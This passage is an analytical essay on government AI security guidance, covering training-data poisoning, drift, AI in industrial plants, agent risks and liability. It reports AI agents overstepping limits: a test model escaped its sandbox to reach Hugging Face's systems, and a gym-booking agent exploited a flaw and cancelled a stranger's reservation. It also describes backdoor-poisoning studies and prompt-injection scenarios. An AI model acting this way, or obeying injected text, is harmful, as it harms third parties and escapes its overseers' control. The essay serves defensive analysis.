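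The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data carefully not to use it for now. This is sensible advice for hospitals that plan to crawl the web, but few do. A hospital is exposed mainly through the model it buys, which was almost certainly trained on crawled pages.

### Maliciously modified data

The guidance on maliciously modified data also covers duplicates, missing descriptions of datasets, and statistical bias, none of which requires an attacker. On statistical bias, the agencies cite an executive order by President Trump.

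The agencies recommend countering deliberate poisoning with software that removes statistically unusual examples before training. This should catch crude attacks but could miss poisoned examples that look ordinary. They also suggest asking several distinct models and taking the majority answer, since the poison may have affected only some of them. That works best if the models learned from different data, because models trained on the same poisoned pages could agree on the same wrong answer. Graf and colleagues note that two well-known training datasets consist entirely of pages from a single source, Common Crawl, which also supplies 97% of the documents in a third.

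### Outnumbering the poison

The agencies also recommend adding more clean data if the poisoned examples are "small in number", to "outnumber" the poison so that the model "forgets" it. Researchers had often made a similar assumption by measuring poison as a share of the training data, which implies that an attacker has to plant more poison as datasets grow.

Five months after the guidance appeared, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

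A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

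The junk filter is a simplified example of why adding clean data may not help. Suppose an attacker reports 250 messages containing the made-up word "quillop" as wanted, and the filter learns a weight of −3 for that word. A stranger's message with both "prize" and "quillop" now scores 2.1 − 3 = −0.9 and reaches the inbox. The owner can add a million honest messages, but none contains "quillop", so training on them doesn't change that weight.

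The study tested only simple backdoors in models that were small by current standards. When the researchers kept training on clean data after the poisoned data, one backdoor slowly weakened, which gives some support to the agencies' idea of forgetting if the clean data comes last. The backdoors from initial training also did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

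Later work makes that last point less reassuring. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, and it survived ordinary post-training. In the most effective version, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests. But the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text, roughly 240 times as many tokens as in 250 of Souly's documents. The attack still worked occasionally with far less poisoned text, but the study doesn't establish that a few hundred documents would be enough for a backdoor this complex.

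Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names to the training data, the second model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and no other user's. Their explanation is that without the clean lists for contrast, nothing in the training data linked the German influence to the name rather than to the task of listing numbers.

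This happened only with clean data of the same kind as the poison, and unrelated data weakened the effect. Unfortunately, the agencies suggest producing the extra data by making small variations of existing examples, which are likely to be of the same kind. A developer who hasn't found the poison may also make variations of the poisoned examples.

The advice is better suited to noisy or false data than to backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of general quality rather than backdoors, and found that this loss rises with the poisoned share of the data. Clean data should therefore help against noisy or false examples. The agencies give the advice under the heading of inaccurate information, but they don't warn readers against relying on it to remove a backdoor.

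### Data drift

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives comes to differ from the data it was trained on. For example, the hospital's doctors might start prescribing new drugs, or another hospital might send letters in a new format. The agencies expect drift in any system. They ask operators to watch for it and retrain the model on current data.

They also say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But their own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a company merger, both of which can happen overnight.

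The other half of the rule fails against a patient attacker. He could submit just enough false reports to lower the junk filter's weight on "prize" by 0.1 at each monthly retraining, instead of cutting it from 2.1 to 0.6 in one month. After 11 months the weight is 1.0, which no longer exceeds the threshold, and his messages get through. An owner who follows the rule would call this drift and retrain on recent data, which would add more of the attacker's false reports to the filter's training data. A backdoor may cause no visible change until the attacker uses the trigger.

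Retraining is known to expose models to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied malware detectors whose owners retrain them on the most unusual new files. An attacker can supply such files with harmless contents and correct labels. The results were mixed, and some attacks that fooled the malware detector worked poorly against the separate drift detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) presents one kind of regularly retrained detector as robust to poisoning, at least in its title.

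But drift detectors have weaknesses too. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common detectors can miss real drift if it follows certain patterns. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports that drift below a certain strength was never detected in tests with simulated robots. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of drift. In *Online AutoML* (2026), researchers poisoned training examples by changing their labels, and the drift alarms did not clearly coincide with the poisoned examples.

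Even harmless drift can be hard to see in a system's accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which the agencies cite, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's overall accuracy score hardly changed. A test that compared the images and the model's outputs did detect the change, though with a delay. In fields such as healthcare, the agencies rightly recommend examining the input data as well as performance. But detecting drift this way takes a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the proportion of male patients, their test could detect a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected nothing. A small hospital might need months to collect enough images.

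The source of a change is probably a better clue than its speed. If the junk filter's new reports come from thousands of long-standing users, drift is the likely explanation. If most come from accounts opened in the same week, the owner should investigate, even if the weight is moving slowly. One of the ten practices the agencies recommend, keeping a record of where data comes from, would make this check possible.

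### Certifying training data

Because buyers can't inspect a model's training data, the agencies want developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, to certify that their data "did not contain any known compromised data". The agencies also advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate and to be cautious about models without one.

The word "known" makes such a certificate easy to give, because a developer that never looked for poison can sign it honestly. A developer that looked hard and found some has more to explain. Without the word, however, nobody could sign. The agencies write that prescribing exact filtering methods is impractical, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

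Even if a developer could prove that 99.999% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model was clean, the rest could hold about six times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Certifying a single dataset has another weakness, because Clarke and colleagues found that examples with little effect in one training set can create a backdoor in another. The supplier of the number lists could therefore test them alone and find nothing wrong.

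Developers often disclose much less than the agencies want. In its model card for Llama 3, for example, Meta described the training data as more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, without listing the sources. It is unclear whether any large developer has issued a certificate of the kind the agencies describe, so a hospital that insisted on one might have few models to choose from.

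Elsewhere in the document, the agencies more usefully ask developers to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. Some developers already make such tests possible. The makers of the open Dolma 3 dataset published their filters, so Graf and colleagues could measure that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed them. Attackers can also study published filters and adjust their text until it passes. Even so, a buyer learns more from that figure than from a developer's promise that it knows of no poisoned data.

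## What the guidance asks when AI acts on other systems

A model that leaves an allergy out of a hospital patient's summary puts the patient at risk, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice before prescribing anything. If the system also sends prescriptions to the pharmacy, the drug can be on its way before anyone reads the summary, and correcting the summary later won't undo a dose the patient has already taken. The system also needs a login for the pharmacy's software, and an attacker who can manipulate the model can use that login without stealing it.

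The agencies address this problem in two documents. The December 2025 guidance covers AI in operational technology (OT), such as the systems that run waterworks and power grids, and the 2026 agent guidance mainly covers agents in ordinary IT systems.

### AI in plants and power grids

In the OT guidance, CISA and its co-authors use "safety" to mean only physical safety, because a wrong command to a dam or traffic lights can injure people. The guidance gives operators four principles: understand the risks of AI and train staff in them, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

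The agencies use the Purdue model, a common scheme that divides a plant into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at the lower levels, for example by warning that a pump is wearing out, while language models typically work at the top levels, on data exported from the plant. The firmest advice is that operators "almost certainly should not" rely on language models for safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

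The agencies are more wary of AI that controls a system directly than of AI that only makes recommendations, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise operators to limit direct control unless a human is in the loop. Suppose a water utility has a model that predicts how much chlorine the water needs. If the model only recommends a dose, an operator can check it and enter it under the plant's usual procedure for changes. Nobody can approve an adjustment every few seconds when the model sets the dose itself, so the agencies suggest points at which a person has to step in, based on safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the state of the plant. The utility might let the model move the dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre and have ordinary software call the operator if the model's output is higher or conflicts with a separate sensor's reading.

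People are a weak safeguard if most of the alarms they get are false. The agencies therefore want operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. If a plant has 200 pumps and two develop a fault each month, a model that detects both but also raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy pumps will produce about 12 alarms, of which ten are false. Users may soon stop checking the pumps it flags, even though it classifies about 95% of all the pumps correctly.

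The agencies also want a fallback for every process that depends on AI. Operators should decide in advance how bad the model's output has to be before the plant returns to traditional automation or manual control, and their incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The utility, for example, would keep its old formula for setting the dose from the flow of water. A fallback is important because, as the agencies acknowledge, AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and international AI standards are mostly about IT. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills needed for manual control, and they recommend training staff to check its output with other instruments and their own senses.

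Finally, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back. An attacker who takes over the model can then give the operators bad advice but can't use the model to reach the pumps. This works well for a model that only makes recommendations. A model that sets the chlorine dose needs some route into the plant, so a utility that automates dosing gives up some of this protection.

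### Five kinds of risk from agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

| Risk | What it means | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Poor settings or components give attackers an opening | The system checks permissions only at start-up |
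| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful or unexpected way | An agent hides a vulnerability it has found |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent accepts another's invented answer as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment and keep fragmented logs |

The guidance recommends more than 100 practices across four stages. At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and list it in a registry, so that other systems can refuse unlisted agents. They should also build in points where people can watch the agent, interrupt it, approve its decisions and reverse its actions.

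When building agents, developers should train and test them in simulated environments, limit them to approved tools, and prevent them from changing their own privileges. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a human to approve it as well if the stakes are high. Agreement may add little protection if the agents all run on the same model, since one malicious document could fool them all.

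Under the guidance, organisations that deploy agents should start them with little access and autonomy and expand both gradually. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agent should have no write access to logs, and operators should monitor a running agent's internal steps as well as its outputs.

The agencies don't rank these practices, and few organisations could adopt all of them at once. But the guidance describes an attack in enough detail for organisations to work out which practices matter most.

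### The confused deputy

The guidance describes an organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The guidance doesn't specify the tool, so suppose it looks up suppliers' addresses. The attacker makes it return an address followed by a message that the supplier has a new bank account and that an overdue invoice must be paid today. The agent treats this message, a prompt injection, as an instruction. It changes the account number in the contract and approves the payment.

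Neither the lookup tool nor the attacker has permission to make payments. But the procurement agent can approve them, and the finance system checks only the agent's permission. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone without authority gets a trusted agent to use its own authority on their behalf. The logs record an authorised agent making a payment, so nothing looks wrong until the real supplier asks to be paid.

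| Step | What goes wrong | Recommended measure that could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation gives the agent broad access | Grant only what the task needs, so that the agent can prepare payments but not approve them |
| 2 | The organisation reviews permissions only at deployment | Check every request against a central policy, and issue credentials for privileged actions only when needed |
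| 3 | Other agents come to trust the agent's output | Confirm critical details against a second source |
| 4 | The attacker takes over the lookup tool | Allow only tools and versions that staff regularly verify, and check their responses for unsafe instructions |
| 5 | The agent changes the contract and approves the payment | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions |
| 6 | The logs look legitimate | Record which tool the agent used and what it returned |

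Some of these measures are much more dependable than others. Verifying the tool's version would catch a tampered copy on the organisation's own server, but perhaps not an attack on a supplier's online service, which can change without a new version number. A filter for malicious instructions may miss one that has been reworded. Human approval works if the approver checks the new account number independently, for example by phoning the supplier, but not if they read only the agent's summary. Better logs would shorten the investigation but would not stop the first payment.

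Narrow permissions are the strongest defence because they still hold when an attacker has completely deceived the agent. The £50 refund limit in the customer-service example worked for the same reason. But narrow permissions also make the agent less useful. If it can't approve payments, someone else has to, and the organisation gave it broad access to avoid that.

A system can also check the permissions of whoever made the request instead of the agent's own. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the system had checked the insider's permissions, it would have blocked the deletion. This check is harder in the procurement case, because the software may not be able to tell that the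 payment originated with the tool.

### Only low-risk tasks

The strictest advice in the document is in the introduction, where the agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Anyone who followed this advice would not have set up the procurement agent.

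But the same introduction opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". CISA (2026) said something similar when it announced the document on 1 May. Some of the recommended practices, such as the rules for approving high-stakes actions, also make little sense if every task is low-risk.

The conclusion is softer than the introduction. It advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". If a company's agent has sorted invoices for a year without trouble, the company could let it pay small ones under the conclusion, but probably not under the introduction. The agencies don't define "low-risk" or say whether an organisation that already depends on an agent for critical work should withdraw it.

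By late 2026 many organisations were using agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui published in August, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures don't show how risky the agents' tasks were.

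*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents already allowed certain changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. Some of these changes may be trivial, but a faulty one can take a system offline. The figure had been 75% in July. A fall of 19 points in one month is so large that a different mix of respondents may explain part of it, but companies may also have become more cautious.

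The argument that the advice was out of date when it was published rests partly on the agencies' own publications. The British agency's summary in May was milder than the joint text. It expected benefits "particularly where tasks are repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which does not rule out other tasks. On 24 July, ASD (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" and advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Defending a network is a sensitive task, since an agent that investigates a break-in may need to read confidential logs and disconnect computers.

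On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice that covers higher-risk deployments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should run such agents in robust sandboxes, block network connections by default, use short-lived credentials where possible, and be able to halt the agents immediately. The advice is useful, but under a strict reading, the joint text from May rules out the deployments it covers. The joint text has not been withdrawn, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition issued in July, was still online with changes dated 10 September.

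The case for giving agents little access at first is that nobody can yet test them well enough to know which ones can safely have more. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during a test, so a year of good results is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. An organisation can add access later, but it may not be able to recover money or data lost because an agent had too much.

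Events that summer supported the cautious side. ASD's July notice responded to an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had to solve a benchmark. To get the solution, they exploited a previously unknown flaw, left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. The test shows that a sandbox can fail against a capable model, which weakens one of the main controls for higher-risk use. It doesn't show how often a deployed agent would break out of its environment, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

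On balance, "only" was already unrealistic in May for the infrastructure and defence organisations the agencies were addressing. It is still a sensible default for an organisation without staff to run sandboxes or watch an agent in real time. A more practical test from the NCSC, reported by Greenberg, is that organisations should not deploy an agent unless they can understand, monitor and contain what it does. This test depends on what the organisation can control as well as on the task, so a well-equipped bank could pass it where a small firm would fail.

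### The gym booking

A task that looks low-risk can also turn out to be risky. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit, although PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports several weeks. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, so the assistant removed a stranger from the list. When he asked it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

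The man works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and a reader commenting on Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) doubted the story because its source had a financial interest. But the story isn't technically surprising, since the booking software reportedly lacked adequate authorisation checks.

On 11 August, the day after ABC News reported the incident, ASD (2026) issued a reminder that described the incident as an example of the behaviour risks in the May guidance, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that the user didn't intend. ASD told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect third-party services or other users.

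The first part of this advice would not have helped, because booking a gym class is already a low-risk, non-sensitive task. There is also no sign that the man gave his agent unusual access. The gym's software gave every user too much access, and he couldn't have known that when he made his request. Human approval would have helped, because the agent would have had to ask him before it cancelled a stranger's place. ASD also advised organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. For the gym's other customers, that is the more important advice, because they can't control how someone else sets up an agent.

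## Who is responsible for security: provider, deployer or user

After the gym incident, ASD gave advice to people who use agents and to organisations that run online services, but it didn't say who should be accountable to the stranger who lost a place. The joint documents address such questions by assigning duties by role, but they don't all use the same roles.

### One firm, two roles

The NCSC guidelines define a provider as whoever develops or commissions an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. They define a user as whoever provides inputs and receives outputs. According to a table from Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the EU's AI Act defines a provider in nearly the same way, but adds that it makes no difference whether anyone pays.

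The meaning of "deployer" varies between documents. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A law firm that uses a chatbot by subscription is therefore a deployer under the Act, but not under the 2024 guidance, which covers only organisations that run the system themselves. The 2026 guidance on agents instead refers to developers, vendors and operators, without defining them.

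These roles describe what an organisation does with a particular system, so one firm can have two at once. The firm that sells a customer-service assistant is a provider to the online shops and a user of the model company's model. The NCSC counts "providers incorporating an external AI component" as users. The hospital in the deployment example is a deployer because it runs a vendor's model. If it trains the model further on its own letters and offers the result to its doctors under the hospital's name, it also fits the definition of a provider.

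### The rule in the 2023 guidelines

The NCSC and its partners write that the simple arrangement of one provider and one user is becoming uncommon. They cite a think-tank paper that describes seven types of interaction between AI developers. They argue that users in supply chains with several developers typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand, evaluate or address the risks, so providers of AI components should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further ...".

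The provider first builds in whatever controls it can and makes the most secure setting the default. If risks remain, it tells its users which ones they and their own users are accepting, and how to use the component securely. For example, a model company can't rule out prompt injection, so it warns a customer-service firm that uses its model. The firm limits refunds to £50 and warns the shops it serves that an attacker might still get £50 per order. A shop that won't accept that risk can switch refunds off.

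The weakness is that the guidelines treat users as "accepting" a risk once the provider has disclosed it, though the agencies acknowledge that users may not be able to evaluate it. The provider also decides which risks it can't mitigate, and the agencies give no test for telling an impossible fix from an expensive one. A model company could publish one sentence about "malicious inputs" and consider its duty done. A firm using the model would benefit more from knowing how often such attacks succeeded in tests and which actions the model should never take on its own.

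The agencies also don't explain what taking responsibility involves after something goes wrong. They don't mention compensation, so a provider could fix the flaw, apologise and leave its customers with the losses without breaching the guidelines.

### Did the burden move back to the customer?

The later documents contain many more tasks for customers.

| Document | Main duties of the maker | Main duties of the customer |
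|---|---|---|
| The 2023 guidelines | Take responsibility for outcomes down the chain, disclose remaining risks, advise on safe use | Handle the aspects of security that the provider has clearly assigned to it |
| The 2024 deployment guidance | Supply a threat model | Demand the threat model, write security into contracts, document and accept remaining risks |
| The 2025 data guidance | Filter training data and give evidence that the filters work | Verify outside data and review the maker's claims |
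| The 2026 agent guidance | Build in identities, human control points, logs and rollback | Limit the agent's access, monitor it, approve high-impact actions, assign accountability |

In the 2024 guidance, the NSA tells deployers to identify each party's role and how that party is accountable for it. For data from third parties, it suggests contract terms based on two of CISA's performance goals, on suppliers reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. If a supplier can't meet the deployer's standards, the deployer should make sure it understands the risk and accepts it. The agencies still prefer products that are secure by design, but they describe the maker of such a product as one that "takes an active interest" in security outcomes, which is weaker than taking responsibility for them.

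Under the 2025 data guidance, the duty to keep malicious or inaccurate material out of datasets crawled from the web falls mainly on providers. These datasets have no curator to share the work, so the NSA and its partners write that it is "incumbent on organizations" that use the data. This wording most resembles a return to customer responsibility, but the organisations that crawl the web for training data are mostly model developers. The agencies also write that builders of foundation models must make "every effort" to filter their data, while customers should review a model's security claims "if possible".

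Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) nevertheless draws several tasks for customers from the guidelines. It recommends that companies audit existing AI projects, have security, legal, data science and procurement staff review outside models together, and require vendors to verify their data. A law firm has reason to stress what its clients can do, but the emphasis also shows how customers are likely to read the document.

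The agent guidance starts each stage with a note about who should read it. Design is mainly for developers, development for developers and vendors, and deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The agencies don't divide the deployment and operation tasks between vendors and operators. If a vendor hosts a payment agent for a bank, both are supposed to monitor the agent's internal steps, which perhaps only the vendor can see. Both are also supposed to make sure a person approves high-impact actions, although only the bank knows which payments are unusual.

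The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents in their policies, but they don't suggest who should have either. The bank's policy can make one of its managers accountable, but it can't bind the vendor. In an appendix, they advise organisations to use only components that the system's owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. In 2023 the agencies made providers responsible because users typically lack that understanding. Taken literally, the appendix would rule out language models for nearly everyone, since the same document warns that complex models can behave in ways "even their creators did not foresee".

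The documents mostly address different readers, and the agencies have not reversed the 2023 rule. The 2024 guidance refers readers to the 2023 guidelines for design and development. But none of the three later texts repeats the rule, and a customer who reads only the newest one will find a long list of customers' duties and little about what to expect from a provider. Only the advice in the appendix conflicts with the reasoning of 2023.

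### A malicious instruction in the customer's own documents

A shop gives the customer-service assistant its product manuals so that it can answer technical questions. One manual, from a regular supplier, contains an instruction in white text on a white page to send shoppers to a new warranty website, which belongs to an attacker. Some shoppers enter their card details there.

The model company and the firm both knew that such attacks happen, but neither had seen the manual. The shop knew where the manual came from but had no reason to look for invisible text. The £50 refund limit doesn't help, because the harm is in what the assistant writes. The agencies acknowledge that input controls can only "partially mitigate" common risks of this kind, so a filter on incoming documents might have missed the instruction. But the firm could have used ordinary code to remove links to any website the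 shop had not approved, and could have written that code once for all shops.

The shoppers bear the loss first. The shop may then compensate them to keep their business, while the firm pays only if a contract or law requires it. Under the 2023 rule, the firm should be responsible for this attack because it invited shops to upload documents and had an easy way to limit the damage. The answer would be different if the firm had supplied the link filter and the shop had switched it off after a clear warning.

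### A hidden flaw in a free model

A small company downloads a free model, trains it further on medical texts, and sells it to clinics as a tool for checking prescriptions. The original model contains a backdoor that makes it approve any dose when a certain phrase appears in the patient's notes. Hu and colleagues found that further training doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor.

Perhaps nobody knew that the model had a trigger phrase. The clinics knew the least. The publisher may have trained the model on poisoned web pages without noticing, and the company can't search for a phrase it has never seen. The NSA recommends inspecting imported models, which would catch malicious code in the file, but the file may not contain any.

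The company still had more choices than the clinics. It could have picked a model with better-documented training data, or used ordinary code to compare every dose with a published maximum. That check stops a dangerous dose whatever the model answers, so the company could have limited the backdoor's effect without finding it. The publisher could have filtered its data better, but it earned nothing from the download, and free licences commonly disclaim all warranties. The 2023 rule makes no exception for free components, so in principle the publisher shares responsibility, but in practice the clinics can complain only to the company, which can't recover the cost from anyone else.

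### A silent update

The customer-service firm has its model label each refund request "normal" or "suspicious", and its code sends the suspicious ones to a member of staff. The model company then replaces the model with one that is better at spotting fraud but writes "potentially fraudulent" instead of "suspicious". The code doesn't recognise the new label, so it pays those refunds. If four such requests a day get through at £50 each, the shops lose £6,000 in a month.

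In this case, the model company changed the model without knowing the firm's code, and the firm didn't know about the change. The NCSC guidelines ask providers to help users evaluate model changes, for example with preview access and versioned APIs, which let a customer stay on a fixed version for a time. Either measure would have given the firm a chance to find the fault. The NSA advises running a full evaluation before moving to a new version, but a customer can't follow this advice without knowing that the version has changed.

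The firm also made a mistake, because its code should have sent every request without a recognised label to staff. An unexpected answer would then have caused a delay instead of a payment. The shops had no part in this, but they lose the money unless the firm refunds them. It would be fair for the firm to repay the shops and recover part of the sum from the model company, because the model company could have prevented the loss with an email.

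### Provider responsibility or shared responsibility

One argument for holding providers responsible is that a maker can fix a flaw once for everyone. Another is that customers can't retrain the model, see attacks on other customers, or find out what data it was trained on. A provider that has to cover its customers' losses also has more reason to test before release than one that only has to warn them. Finally, making one party responsible reduces the risk that each company in the supply chain assumes another has done the testing.

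Cloud companies usually divide responsibility according to who controls each part of the system. A customer who rents a bare server has to update its operating system, while the cloud company looks after the building and the hardware. A customer who subscribes to a finished application leaves the updates to the cloud company but still decides who can log in and what data to store.

A good argument supports this division of responsibility. A provider can't know that a shop gave every employee an administrator's password, or that a clinic uses a general chatbot to calculate doses. If providers had to pay for the harm caused by such choices, they would probably forbid many useful applications or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. Customers would also have less reason to be careful.

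However, the division works best when both sides can see the boundary and it stays in place. A cloud customer can check whether a folder is public, and the setting normally doesn't change on its own. In the refund example, the firm's safeguard depended on the wording of the model's answers, so a change by the model company broke it. Shared responsibility for AI therefore needs to include a duty to give notice of changes, which dividing up settings and passwords doesn't provide.

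The two approaches are easier to combine than they seem, since the 2023 guidelines already tell providers to state clearly which aspects of security users are responsible for. A sensible reading is that the provider is responsible for everything it has not clearly assigned to the customer, and can assign only what the customer can see and control. The shop would then be accountable for having switched off the link filter. But the company with the prescription tool couldn't make the clinics responsible for a backdoor by mentioning the possibility in its terms.

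### What the law adds

The joint guidance has no legal force, but three EU laws cover some of the same topics. These laws also matter outside the EU. For example, according to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI on the EU market or whose AI output is used there.

| EU law | Security duties that apply by early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Protection of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties for high-risk systems, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
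| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Most other duties, in December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | None | Liability for products put on the market after 8 December 2026 |

The AI Act's main security rule is for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to address. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley reports that the EU delayed the rule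 mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. A shop's chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the rule would not cover it even once it applies.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) already requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty does more to prevent theft and sabotage of the model than to protect customers from harm the model might cause. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Both articles depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", much as the joint guidance does.

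Under the Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under the July amendments, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must then tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This closely resembles the 2023 disclosure rule, with one large exception. The original provider has no duty to disclose if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do in a single sentence in its terms.

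Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and help they will give, but suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, says that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest.

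The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's page on reporting under the Act. Heaton (2026), in *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, notes that most of the Act doesn't apply until December 2027 and that the reporting duty doesn't cover software sold as an online service. The duty therefore probably doesn't apply to the customer-service assistant, but it would apply to a version that shops install on their own computers.

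The European Union's Product Liability Directive comes closest to deciding who pays. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and the new version extends this to AI and other software, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. That version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software updates within its control.

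But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The shops could not recover their £6,000 this way. A patient who received a dangerous dose could claim from the company that sold the prescription tool, even though the flaw came from the free model. The patient could also claim from the model's publisher, unless it released the model outside any commercial activity.

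The company could still defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This may well be true of a backdoor with an unknown trigger, in which case the patient would get nothing under the Directive. Another defence protects a firm that modified someone else's product if the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect. That is easy to apply to a car with new seats, but further training can change every weight in a model, so courts will have to decide what counts as an unaffected part.

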